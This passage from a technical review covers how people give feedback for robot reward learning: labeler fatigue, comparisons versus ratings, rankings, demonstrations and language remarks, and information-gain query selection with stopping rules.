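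Other researchers have had mixed results. In the literature that Hess and colleagues review, some surveys show no effect of a question's position, and several show answers improving for the first six to ten questions and then getting worse. The longest experiment in the review, with 96 choices, also showed improvement and then decline. In another, with 16 choices, the final answer was the most reliable.

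The setting may matter as much as the number of questions. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed people about high-speed internet service, some by mail and some online. Answer quality declined online as the questions went on but held steady by mail, perhaps because people can put a paper form down and return to it later. Labelers at a screen are more like the online group, although the online surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed showed no steady decline.

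Sawtooth Software's conference presentation *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) covers three studies that asked each person to make 32 choices. The researchers looked for fatigue in people's self-reports, in their answers to trap questions and in how well a statistical model fitted their choices. They concluded that fatigue exists but has limited implications for people who run such surveys. Sawtooth sells survey software, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but measuring fatigue in three ways is a good idea that robotics researchers could copy.

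These results apply only partly to robot clips. The basic task is similar, since in both cases people weigh a few features and pick an option, and much the same formula describes their choices. It's therefore reasonable to expect a user who answers 10 or 20 comparisons to learn at least as much as they tire.

Lapses in attention, however, probably do more damage when people watch video than when they answer a survey. A survey prints the travel time and the toll on the page, where a distracted person can still read them, but a robot clip may show a collision for half a second, and anyone who looks away misses it. The surveys are also far shorter than a labeling job. The lack of decline over sixteen choices is therefore weak evidence for a project that needs 700 labels, and the experiment with 96 choices suggests that a decline eventually occurs.

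### Labeling the same thing for weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed a labeling project over a much longer period. Three students marked 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets from mid-March to late May.

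Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement between the three students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

They also looked for signs that the students were labeling without much thought, by counting how many times in a row each one gave the same label. These runs averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training round and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two of the students. Their runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch on, which is also when agreement dropped most.

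The change in run length is suggestive, but small enough to have other causes. In the finished data set, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels in those proportions were shuffled at random, the average run would be about 1.6 labels long. If hardly any tweets were positive and the rest were split evenly between negative and neutral, the average would be about 2. A moderate shift in the content of the later batches could therefore lengthen the runs even if the students were as attentive as before.

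Labelling speed was a poor guide to quality. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but labelling sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. The three students also took about as long to label tweets they all agreed on as tweets they disagreed on. This fits the argument that people can speed up for good or bad reasons.

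Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. When all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute, agreement was 98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may also have talked if they were in the same room.

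Other conditions also changed over the ten weeks, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate. The students spread their work over more days in the later batches, as deadlines and the end of the semester approached. The decline may therefore reflect fatigue, competing coursework, less contact among the students, or gradually diverging standards. Because the students had days off during those weeks, the decline is also weak evidence of how a single long session affects one person.

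The study's count of consecutive identical answers is probably its most useful part for robot labeling, because comparisons make the count easier to interpret. If the program puts each clip on the left or right at random, an attentive person's answers should split evenly between the two sides whatever the clips show. Chance alone then produces about three runs of five or more in every 100 answers, so a run of five means little. A run of ten or more should appear in fewer than one in ten sessions of 100 answers and would be worth a closer look.

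### A proposed test for biased labels

If tired labelers just make more random mistakes, collecting more labels can compensate. The damage is harder to repair if fatigue pushes their answers in a particular direction. For example, people might miss small collisions more often towards the end of a session. Clips in which the arm moves fast and bumps into things would then win more comparisons than they should. A reward model trained on those labels would learn that bumps hardly matter, and more labels from tired people would reinforce this.

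Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the arithmetic for a related problem in language models. They are concerned with raters who compare chatbot responses under stressful or distressing conditions. In their model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from people in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring one response by δ, the overall preference becomes:

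P(observed) = P(normal) + f × δ

If 20% of labels are affected and the change is 15 percentage points, a 50% split becomes 53%. This shifts the reward difference between the two responses by about 0.12. The shift is small for any one pair, but it doesn't average out with more data, and training can amplify it if it recurs across many similar pairs.

These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis, five predictions and a pilot study. They did not measure any effect of the raters' state on their labels, and they say the size of any real effect is unknown. The pilot would analyse the output of three published versions of a language model to see whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It couldn't show that the raters' state had caused any differences between the versions.

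One of the predictions, that raters will favour emotionally validating responses more the longer they have been exposed to the material, comes close to a test of fatigue. Testing it requires records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which the companies that collect the data keep private.

A robotics lab is in a better position because it usually collects its own labels. If it stores the time and an anonymous labeler code with each one, it can check whether a person's choices drift over a session. Watching a robot move cans is unlikely to cause the distress that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, but the same check would reveal whether labelers overlook more collisions as the session goes on.

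### What nobody has measured in robot labeling

None of the robot studies discussed here tracks the quality of people's answers over a labeling session of several hours. Even in the 42-person experiment, each person labeled for only about half an hour. Christiano and colleagues collected up to five hours of labels for a single Atari game, but they pooled the labels in the published results.

Without measurements, some researchers assume a plausible number for the effect of fatigue. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated annotators whose performance fell by 2% with fatigue in one set of experiments and 4% in another. A program that considered mood and fatigue when assigning work led to fewer errors than one that ignored them. This is a reasonable test of the program, but it doesn't measure how much fatigue harms real people's performance, because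 the size of that harm was an input to the simulation.

Existing labels from robot training can't easily fill the gap, because the clips change during the session. As the robot improves, later clips are often closer in quality, and a program with active query selection may select pairs whose labels it can't yet predict. People could therefore make more mistakes because the comparisons got harder, even if they weren't tired. A proper test would draw the pairs from a fixed set and show them to each person in a different random order, as the choice surveys did.

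The measurement would not take long. Suppose researchers want to know whether repeat consistency, the share of repeated comparisons that get the same answer as before, falls from 79% in the first hour to 69% in the last. That would correspond to a rise in the error rate from 12% to about 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, they would need roughly 300 repeated pairs from each of the two hours, with both showings of a pair in the same hour. At 12 seconds per comparison, the 600 repeats would take two hours in total, or about six minutes each for 20 people who are already labeling for several hours.

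## Choosing between pairs, ratings, rankings, demonstrations and words

Designers concerned about the time and effort that comparisons take can instead ask people to score a single clip, put several clips in order, perform the task, or describe what the robot should change. These forms of feedback differ in how long they take, how demanding they are, and how much information they give the learning program. A form that does well in one respect can do badly in another.

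### Four kinds of question in one study

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tried four kinds of question on 144 online participants. Half worked on a lunar-lander game, in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags, and the other half on one-word captions for photographs.

| Kind of question | Lunar lander | Photo captions |
|---|---|---|
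| Demonstration | Fly the lander with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Thumbs rating | Give one clip a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Give one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Comparison | Choose the better of two clips | Choose the better of two captions |
| Marking | Select the best part of one clip | Select the parts of the photo that best support a caption |

Each person answered five questions of every kind for one of the two tasks. The order varied between people, so practice and tiredness should have affected all four kinds about equally.

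Choosing between two clips of the lander took people significantly longer than flying it themselves or giving a thumbs rating. They were also less confident in their choices, and they rated comparisons as more mentally demanding than thumbs ratings. Marking the best part of a clip took even longer, and people found it the most frustrating, most needlessly complicated and hardest to use kind of question.

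Comparisons may take longer than thumbs ratings mostly because people have to watch two clips instead of one. The results with captions also suggest this. Two words take hardly any longer to read than one, and with captions, comparisons and thumbs ratings did not differ significantly in time.

People were also less sure of their choices between two captions than of their thumbs ratings, so viewing time can't explain the lower confidence. One likely reason is that two options can be equally good or bad, while a single landing usually either succeeds or fails.

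Even so, people ranked comparisons second of the four kinds for both tasks. With the lander, they put flying first and thumbs ratings third. With captions, they put thumbs ratings first and typing third. Marking came last both times. Lander players therefore preferred comparisons to thumbs ratings, even though thumbs ratings were quicker, took less effort and left them more confident. Koppol and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps a thumbs-down seemed too blunt for a landing that almost worked.

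The study measured mental load in two ways and got conflicting results. Participants rated their own effort, and they also pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slow reactions to the circle suggest that the main task takes up a lot of attention. With captions, people rated marking as the most effortful kind of question but reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. With the lander, marking again got the highest effort ratings, but the only significant difference in reactions was that people were slower while flying than while giving thumbs ratings.

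Koppol and colleagues suggest that people who spent longer on a question had more opportunities to respond to the circle. It may also matter that people can look away from a photograph without missing anything, but not from a falling spacecraft. Reaction times would then reflect how continuously people have to watch the task rather than how hard it feels. For a long labeling job, the effort ratings are probably the better guide to whether people will want to continue.

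The study included only five questions of each kind, so it can't show which kind tires people most over an hour. It also didn't test whether the answers were correct or how well a robot would learn from them, so a thumbs-up could still be less useful than a comparison, even when people give it faster and more confidently.

### When demonstrating is harder work

Flying the lander takes four keys, and a flight lasts about as long as a clip showing one. Few robots are that easy to operate. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses the NASA-TLX questionnaire to compare the workload of two groups of 12 people. One group answered comparison questions about a simulated robot arm, and the other had guided an arm by hand in an earlier study.

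| NASA-TLX score | Comparisons | Guiding by hand | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Very unlikely (p = 0.002) |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | Quite possibly (p = 0.2) |
| Overall workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | Easily (p = 0.7) |

Physical demand is one of six scales in the overall score, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Comparisons clearly took less physical effort, but there is little sign that they took less mental effort.

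Each set of questions in the comparison group also came with a sentence naming the feature to look at, and this kind of explanation significantly reduced workload in the same study. Comparisons without that sentence would probably have scored somewhat worse than 17.4. The groups were small and made up of different people, so even the direction of the difference in mental effort is uncertain.

These results don't contradict the lander study, because the task largely determines which form of feedback takes less effort. Demonstrations suit tasks that a person can perform well with the available controls. They are hard work when the person has to push a heavy robot arm through the movement, and impossible for a backflip or for a user who can't move the arm at all. The effort of comparing clips depends less on the controls and more on how long and how similar the clips are.

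People don't always prefer to give demonstrations, even easy ones. Coming up with a word for a caption takes more initiative than approving one, and participants ranked typing third even though they were more confident in captions they had typed themselves than in any other answer about the photographs.

Demonstrations contain far more data than comparisons. If the lander accepts one of four commands at each moment, a demonstration lasting 100 moments is one of 4¹⁰⁰ possible flights and provides up to 200 bits. A person who marks the best part of a 100-moment clip selects one of 5,050 possible sections, which provides up to 12.3 bits. Koppol and colleagues expected questions with more possible answers to be harder and were surprised that demonstrations were among the easiest. They suggest people use mental shortcuts and never consider most of the possible flights.

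Most of those 200 bits record the exact timing of key presses, including mistakes, and have little to do with what the person wants. If a clumsy pilot tilts the lander, the program has to infer whether the pilot meant to. A comparison contains much less data, but all of it concerns which behaviour the person prefers.

Demonstrations and comparisons also work well together. A few demonstrations can give the program a rough idea of the task, and comparisons can then correct what the demonstrations got wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* takes this approach, on the grounds that someone who struggled to keep a knife away from bystanders while guiding the arm will probably struggle again in another demonstration. It is easier to choose between two clips that differ in how far the knife stays from bystanders.

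### Stars for single attempts

A star rating needs only one clip and allows more than two answers. A five-star rating can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, while a comparison needs two clips and carries at most one bit. Star ratings could therefore provide more than four times as much information per clip watched.

In practice, robots can still learn faster from comparisons. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people to teach the humanoid robot Pepper to play cup-and-ball, in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The robot started from a movement that missed. One group rated each throw from one to five stars, while the other watched two throws at a time and picked the better one. Teaching stopped after five catches in a row or after 80 throws.

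| Result | Stars | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Throws until the first catch | 36 | 19 |
| Share of throws caught | 18% | 30% |
| People whose robot never made five catches in a row | 8 | 3 |
| Average teaching time | 6 min 29 s | 7 min 12 s |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the difference in teaching time is not. The two groups also gave similar ratings for workload, enjoyment, usability and the robot's competence. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person tried only one form and could not compare the two. Koppol and colleagues did find differences, and their participants had used all four kinds of question.

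Interviews suggest that learning was slower with stars partly because many raters became stricter during the session. At first they gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but after the first catch they gave five stars only for catches, so the same near miss could earn five stars early on and three later. Hindemith and colleagues had not shown participants a successful throw, so raters initially had to guess what deserved five stars. Choosing the better of two throws doesn't require knowing how good a throw can get, and nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy.

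Two people also gave the robot extra stars to motivate it. Comparisons leave less room for this kind of generosity, because the person has to pick one of the two throws as better.

Ten people in the comparison group thought they had made mistakes, about as many as in the star group. Some found the two throws too similar, and others found it hard to estimate how close the ball had come. The comparison group also replayed throws more often.

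The two groups used different learning programs, which alone could have caused the difference. The one for stars changed the robot's movement after every ten throws, and the one for comparisons after every pair. To check this, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with cameras that measured how far the ball was from the cup, and ran each program 30 times. The program for stars now did better, with 25% of throws caught against 19% for the comparison program. They conclude that people were better at giving comparisons.

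The camera runs show that the star program was not inherently worse, but they may have given it an unfair advantage, because the cameras supplied exact distances and people could give only five levels. Some of the program's drop in performance with human teachers may therefore come from the coarse scale rather than from shifting standards. Rerunning the program with camera distances rounded to five levels would show how much. The practical result for this task is the same either way, because real star ratings are both coarse and subject to shifting standards.

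Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that both clips are bad. A comparison between two dangerous movements still produces a winner, and the label doesn't show that the person would have rejected both.

A thumbs rating avoids some of the problems with star ratings because it needs only one standard, but it becomes less informative as the robot improves. If nine out of ten landings succeed, a thumbs rating provides at most 0.47 bits on average. It also can't distinguish a smooth landing from a rough one if both pass, while a comparison between two passing landings can still provide a full bit.

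### How much better, and in what order

Bıyık's (2022) thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes several ways to get more information from a person who is already comparing clips. In a scale question, the person marks how strongly they prefer one clip, for example with a slider. In a ranking, they put three or more clips in order. In a best-of-many question, they pick their favourite from a larger set.

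A slider helps because, unlike a plain choice, it records how strongly a person prefers one clip to another. Suppose a person slightly prefers clip A to clip B and strongly prefers A to clip C. Two plain choices would both return "A", leaving it unclear whether B is better than C. Two slider answers would suggest that B is better, without a third question. If a person can reliably use ten positions on the slider, each answer carries up to 3.3 bits. If they can only distinguish "slightly" from "strongly" in each direction, there are four possible answers and at most 2 bits.

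The extra information is only as reliable as the person's use of the scale. One user may push the slider to the end for every choice, and another may stay near the middle. A user's idea of "much better" could also shift during a session, as the star ratings did. The direction of the answer is more reliable, and a program can always ignore the strength and treat the answer as an ordinary comparison. At worst, the time spent setting the slider is wasted. A designer would need to know how long that takes, but none of the studies discussed here reports it.

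Rankings use each viewing more efficiently than pairwise comparisons. Someone who orders four clips has in effect answered six comparisons, which would have taken 12 viewings if asked one at a time. The order carries up to 4.6 bits of information, or 1.15 per clip, compared with 0.5 per clip for a single comparison. Picking only the best of four carries up to 2 bits, or 0.5 per clip, so it is no more efficient than comparing pairs if watching takes up most of the time.

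These figures assume that the person watches each clip once and remembers it. That seems realistic for routes drawn on a map, but less so for four eight-second videos of a robot arm moving a can. People may have to replay earlier clips to place a later one, which would reduce the time saved. The six answers also aren't independent. A labeler who misses a collision in one clip may rank it too high, and that mistake can make up to three of the six pairs wrong.

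There is one problem that rankings can solve and anonymous comparisons can't. Suppose a robot tosses objects, half of its users want the near basket, and half want the far one. Each group dislikes the other basket even more than a miss. The two groups then have these orders:

- near basket, miss, far basket
- far basket, miss, near basket

For every pair of outcomes, the pooled comparisons split evenly, as they would if nobody cared where the object landed. Complete rankings reveal the disagreement, because only two of the six possible orders appear. Bıyık uses rankings to learn such "multimodal" rewards, which contain more than one set of preferences. Ordinary comparisons could also separate the groups if the designer stores an anonymous code for each labeler and each labeler answers enough comparisons.

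### Saying what to change

Comparative language lets a person tell the robot why they prefer a clip, which none of these other forms does. The person watches one clip and types a remark such as "move slower" or "stay farther from the stove". In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the adults with paralysis gave spoken or written feedback in about six minutes, which suggests that words can be practical even for people who find other forms difficult.

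The robot needs to know what the remark means in terms of movement. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a program that represents clips and remarks as lists of numbers in the same space. A clip is a point in that space, and a remark works like an arrow:

position of the improved clip = position of the clip shown + arrow for the remark

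The improved clip doesn't have to exist. The program works out where it would be and records that the person prefers it to the clip they saw. It then fits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, as it would for an ordinary comparison.

The choice of remark provides a second kind of evidence. Someone who asks for more distance from the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the program treats the requested improvement as worth more to this person than the improvements other remarks would have brought. In simulation, rewards learned from both kinds of evidence were more accurate than rewards learned from either alone.

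Yang and colleagues tested the method on ten people with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person answered 20 comparisons and gave 20 remarks. Half started with comparisons and half with remarks. After every five comparisons or remarks, they rated the program's current best clip. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth remark.

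Remarks took 11.3% less time per question than comparisons on average, including typing, but their times varied more. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, a later and longer account of the work, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the saving to watching one clip instead of two and not having to choose between near-equal clips. The saving is modest for a method that halves the number of clips, so thinking of a remark and typing it probably used up much of the time saved. Speaking the remarks might be faster than typing them.

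Participants' opinions differed more sharply than the times:

| People who found the method satisfactory (of 10) | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of time | 9 | 1 |
| Convenient | 6 | 8 |
| Adaptable | 8 | 3 |

A saving of 11% is hardly enough to explain nine votes against one. People may have been judging how quickly the robot improved rather than how long each answer took. The same ten people had also just practised using remarks in another experiment with the same robot, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the results.

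That earlier experiment used remarks as direct corrections. After each remark, the robot switched to another recorded movement that fitted it, for up to ten rounds. This is useful for a quick adjustment, but in simulation the robot never quite reached the best movement. It treated each remark separately and could go back and forth between two good options. Learning a reward avoids this by taking all the remarks into account.

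Comparative language also needs preparation that comparisons don't. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 robot movements in advance, along with 496 sentences about speed, distance from the pan, and success with the spoon. If each of these can go up or down, there are six basic remarks, so an answer carries at most 2.6 bits of information. The program could misunderstand remarks even within this narrow range, and in two simulated tasks it matched them to the right direction of change about 85% and 83% of the time.

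Remarks that the program wasn't prepared for are a bigger problem. It can handle only objects that appeared in its training, and only one change at a time. A vague request such as "Be careful around that stove" could mean that the robot should slow down or that it should keep its distance, and Hirota and colleagues leave such requests to future work. Comparisons aren't limited by vocabulary, since a person can prefer a clip for a reason that nobody anticipated.

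### Several questions about the same pair

Labelers can also explain a choice by answering separate questions about speed, care and other qualities, as they did in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, where this saved time per label.

However, each pair took longer because people answered several questions about it. If the published speed-up of 1.85 applied equally to every task, the five questions about each pair of toast videos took about 2.7 times as long as one ordinary comparison, and the ten questions for the shorts took about 5.4 times as long. A designer who plans a session by the number of pairs needs to allow for the extra time.

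The robots did much better with the separate answers. The table shows how often they succeeded over 20 trials per task, compared with robots trained on a larger set of ordinary comparisons:

| Task | Ordinary comparisons | Several questions per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 77% | 94% |
| Plate the toast | 10% | 70% |
| Fold the shorts | 30% | 55% |
| Put the cube into the chosen bowl | 19% | 81% |

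Separate questions can help when two runs have different faults. In the earlier toast example, a labeler can mark the run that dropped the toast as more hygienic and the one that used the gripper as better at plating, without deciding which fault is worse. People could also write their own criteria for the toast task, and they came up with 41 different phrases over 295 pairs. On the shorts task, early labels concerned whether each fold had happened at all, and as the robot improved, later ones concerned wrinkles and alignment.

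The advantage was much smaller in one simulated task, where a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order. Robots trained on separate answers succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for robots trained on a similar number of ordinary comparisons. With three training runs each, that gap could be due to chance.

How the robot uses the answers also matters. In the successful version, it receives a separate score for each quality and can aim for high values on all of them. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* also tested a version that averaged the scores into one number and trained the robot in a different way. That version succeeded only 18% of the time on the simulated task, far below the result with ordinary comparisons. Because the training method also changed, averaging may not be the only cause, but the result shows that detailed answers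 don't guarantee a better robot.

Answers to different questions also overlap. Five yes-or-no questions could provide up to 5 bits, but a smoother run is often more careful too, so asking about care after smoothness often adds little. Asking about ten qualities is worth the time only if people's answers differ from one quality to another.

### The forms side by side

The information figures in this table are upper limits, calculated as if people made no mistakes and every possible answer were equally likely. They therefore overstate what a program learns about preferences, especially from demonstrations. The times come from different tasks, and some are given relative to the time for a comparison in the same study. An empty cell means that no study discussed here timed that form of feedback.

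| Form | Time per answer | Most information per answer | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3 to 44 seconds | 1 bit | Needs two clips, and similar clips are hard to judge |
| Thumbs rating | Less than a comparison (lander) | 1 bit | Can't separate two good clips |
| Five stars | At least 5 seconds per throw (cup-and-ball) | 2.3 bits | People's standards shift |
| Slider with ten positions | | 3.3 bits | People may use the scale differently |
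| Ranking of four clips | | 4.6 bits | One misjudged clip affects several pairs |
| Marking the best part of a clip | More than a comparison (lander) | 12.3 bits for 100 moments | People found it the most effortful and frustrating |
| Demonstration | Less than a comparison (lander) | 200 bits for 100 moments and four commands | Depends on skill, and can be physically demanding |
| Comparative language | 11% less than a comparison (spoon task) | 2.6 bits for six possible remarks | Understands only what its training covered |
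| Five questions about one pair | About 2.7 times a comparison (estimate) | 5 bits | Answers overlap, and the robot must be able to use them separately |

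## Choosing which pair to ask next and when to stop

A comparison can yield at most one bit of information, and most yield far less. Active query selection picks the most informative pairs, which can greatly reduce the number of questions. Whether it also saves time depends on how hard those pairs are to judge and how long the program takes to find them.

### How a program picks a pair

Most of these methods use the simpler kind of reward model, a weighted sum of known features. The program doesn't know the weights, so it works with many possible sets of them, or hypotheses. One hypothesis might favour speed and another caution. The program then repeats four steps:

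1. It draws a sample of hypotheses, favouring those that fit the answers so far. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100.
2. For each candidate pair of clips, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how likely a person would be to choose clip A if each hypothesis were true.
3. It turns these predictions into a score for each pair and shows the person the pair with the highest score.
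4. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that this hypothesis gave to the person's answer. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The methods differ mainly in the score they use in the third step.

### A score that favours identical clips

An older score, volume removal, measures how much probability an answer is expected to remove in the fourth step, before rescaling. If p is the average predicted chance that the person picks clip A, the answer "A" removes 1 − p of the total and the answer "B" removes p. The expected amount is therefore:

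volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 50%, so it favours pairs whose answer the program can't predict. But it doesn't distinguish between answers that are unpredictable because the hypotheses disagree and those that are unpredictable because every hypothesis gives both answers a 50% chance.

In the extreme case, the two clips are identical. Every hypothesis gives clip A a 50% chance of being chosen, so any answer halves the probability of every hypothesis, and rescaling restores the original values. The answer provides no information, yet Bıyık and colleagues prove that no pair gets a higher volume removal score. They argue that volume removal worked in earlier research only because the search for the best pair is imperfect. The search tends to stop at another pair that scores well compared with similar ones, and that pair may be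 more informative.

### Measuring what an answer would teach

Information gain is the expected drop in the program's uncertainty about the reward. Measuring that uncertainty directly, before and after every possible answer, would be awkward because the weights can take infinitely many values. Bayes' rule, which is also behind the fourth step above, offers a way around this. For any hypothesis and any answer:

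(probability of the hypothesis after the answer) / (its probability before) = (probability of the answer under that hypothesis) / (average probability of the answer)

Taking logarithms and averaging over all hypotheses and answers turns the left side into the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward. The right side becomes a difference between two uncertainties about the answer, which are much easier to calculate:

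information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction)

H is the binary entropy used earlier to work out the effect of mistakes. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the hypotheses. The best question is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

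The table works this out for three pairs of clips:

| | Identical clips | Nearly identical clips | Clearly different clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hypotheses predict | All give A 50% | Half give A 55%, half give B 55% | Half give A 98%, half give B 98% |
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.14 bits |
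| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.86 bits |

Volume removal gives all three pairs the same score. Information gain scores the clearly different pair more than 100 times as high as the nearly identical pair, which is like a choice between reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The two methods take about the same amount of computing.

This formula takes the person's uncertainty from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a pair as easy whenever one clip has a much higher reward. But a half-second collision can change the reward a lot and still be easy to miss. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

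The program also looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is generally too hard to compute. Bıyık and colleagues claimed to have proved that this shortcut is never much worse than the best sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from largely the same group, says that information gain has no such guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental.

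### Testing the questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two scores in simulation on four tasks: a simple control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot. Across 100 random reward functions, information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. Simulated labelers also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on.

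The simulated labelers answered according to the same formula the program used to predict their answers, so the program's estimate of which questions were easy was correct by design. Only tests with real people could show whether that estimate holds outside the simulation.

Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. For each task, they saw 30 pairs in random order, 15 chosen by each score. After each pair, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the clips apart.

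People found the information-gain questions significantly easier than the volume-removal questions on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and information gain largely avoided them. That difference was significant for driving and tossing. On those two tasks, people also preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. They didn't compare the learned behaviours for the Fetch robot because calculating its best movement would have taken too long.

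This is good evidence that volume removal wastes people's time on pointless questions. But the participants had ranked the features by importance beforehand to help them answer consistently. Someone still working out what they want might find the same questions harder.

The study also doesn't report how long people took to answer. Easier questions are probably faster to answer on average, since people have less reason to replay the clips, but an easy question can still take a while. If one arm drops the can in the last second of an eight-second clip, for example, the person has to watch almost to the end before the choice is obvious.

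Choosing pairs by information gain puts the easiest questions first. As answers come in, the remaining hypotheses become more alike and differ only on finer distinctions. For example, half might predict a 70% chance that the labeler prefers clip A and the other half 30%, so the question would yield only 0.12 bits of information on average. The hardest questions therefore tend to come at the end, when the labeler has been working longest.

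### Letting people answer "about equal"

Even a good method will sometimes show two clips that a person can't separate. An "about equal" option lets the person say so instead of guessing. To use these answers, the program needs a formula for when people will choose the option. Bıyık and colleagues add a number δ to the Bradley-Terry model, which represents the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

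P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R_A − R_B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

When δ is 0, nobody ever chooses "about equal" and the first formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the predictions for a δ of 1, the value used in most of their simulations, when clip A is at least as good as clip B:

| Difference in reward | Picks A | Picks B | "About equal" | Picks B without the option |
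|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 23% | 46% | 45% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 12% |

In the last row, the option cuts wrong answers from 12% to 5%.

Simulated labelers made fewer mistakes when they could answer "about equal", and the program learned faster. Part of the improvement came from the "about equal" answers themselves, because the program learned more slowly on three of the four tasks when it discarded them. The option still helped when the program had to estimate a different δ for each simulated person.

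Real participants in the study never had the option, so it's unclear whether people would use it as the formula predicts. It might save time on near-ties, but a bored labeler could press it just to move on. The program would treat the two clips as having similar rewards, even though the person had hardly looked at them. A lab that offers the option should check whether each labeler uses it more often as the session goes on.

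### When to stop asking

A program that always asks about the most informative pair will keep asking even when it would learn almost nothing from the answer. Bıyık and colleagues assign each pair a cost and choose the pair with the highest information gain minus cost. The program stops when this difference is negative for every pair.

They prove that stopping at this point is optimal, but their argument applies only to a list of questions fixed in advance. Because answers overlap, several questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if it were asked now. So if no single question is worth asking, a list of them isn't either. When the program chooses each question after seeing the last answer, that answer can make another question more valuable than before, so the rule may occasionally stop too early.

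The rule needs a cost in the same unit as the gain. If the cost is time, the designer has to decide how much of a person's time one bit is worth:

cost in bits = seconds per question / seconds the person would spend to provide one bit

Suppose one bit of information is worth two minutes of a person's time. A question that takes 12 seconds must then yield at least 0.10 bits to be worth asking, and one that takes 44 seconds must yield at least 0.37 bits. An early question that yields 0.86 bits is worth asking in either case. A later question that yields 0.12 bits is worth asking if it takes 12 seconds but not if it takes 44, so the program would stop sooner for a person who needs more time to answer.

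The two-minute figure is arbitrary, and none of the studies discussed here measured how much time people would accept. Bıyık and colleagues based their stopping threshold on simulations rather than time. They ran 100 simulated users, found the threshold that would have stopped each one when the learned reward had levelled off, and used the average on 100 new simulated users. The program stopped close to the best moment, but the threshold had been set to produce that result. Gaining another bit of information also doesn't always improve the robot's behaviour. For example, learning exactly how much a user dislikes stairs doesn't help in a flat without stairs.

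For a session of fixed length, dividing the information gain by the time a question takes makes more sense than subtracting a time penalty. Suppose one question would provide 0.86 bits in 40 seconds and another 0.5 bits in 10 seconds. With a penalty of one bit per two minutes, subtraction favours the first question, with 0.53 bits against 0.42. But the first provides only 1.3 bits per minute, and the second provides 3. A program that maximises the gain per question and ignores time will also choose the first.

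The cost can also reflect how hard a pair is to interpret. In one simulation, the program favoured pairs that differed mainly in a single feature, on the assumption that people would find them easier to understand. The cost could also rise with the number of questions already answered, to account for fatigue, but deciding how much it should rise would require the measurements that are still missing.

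### The wait for the next question

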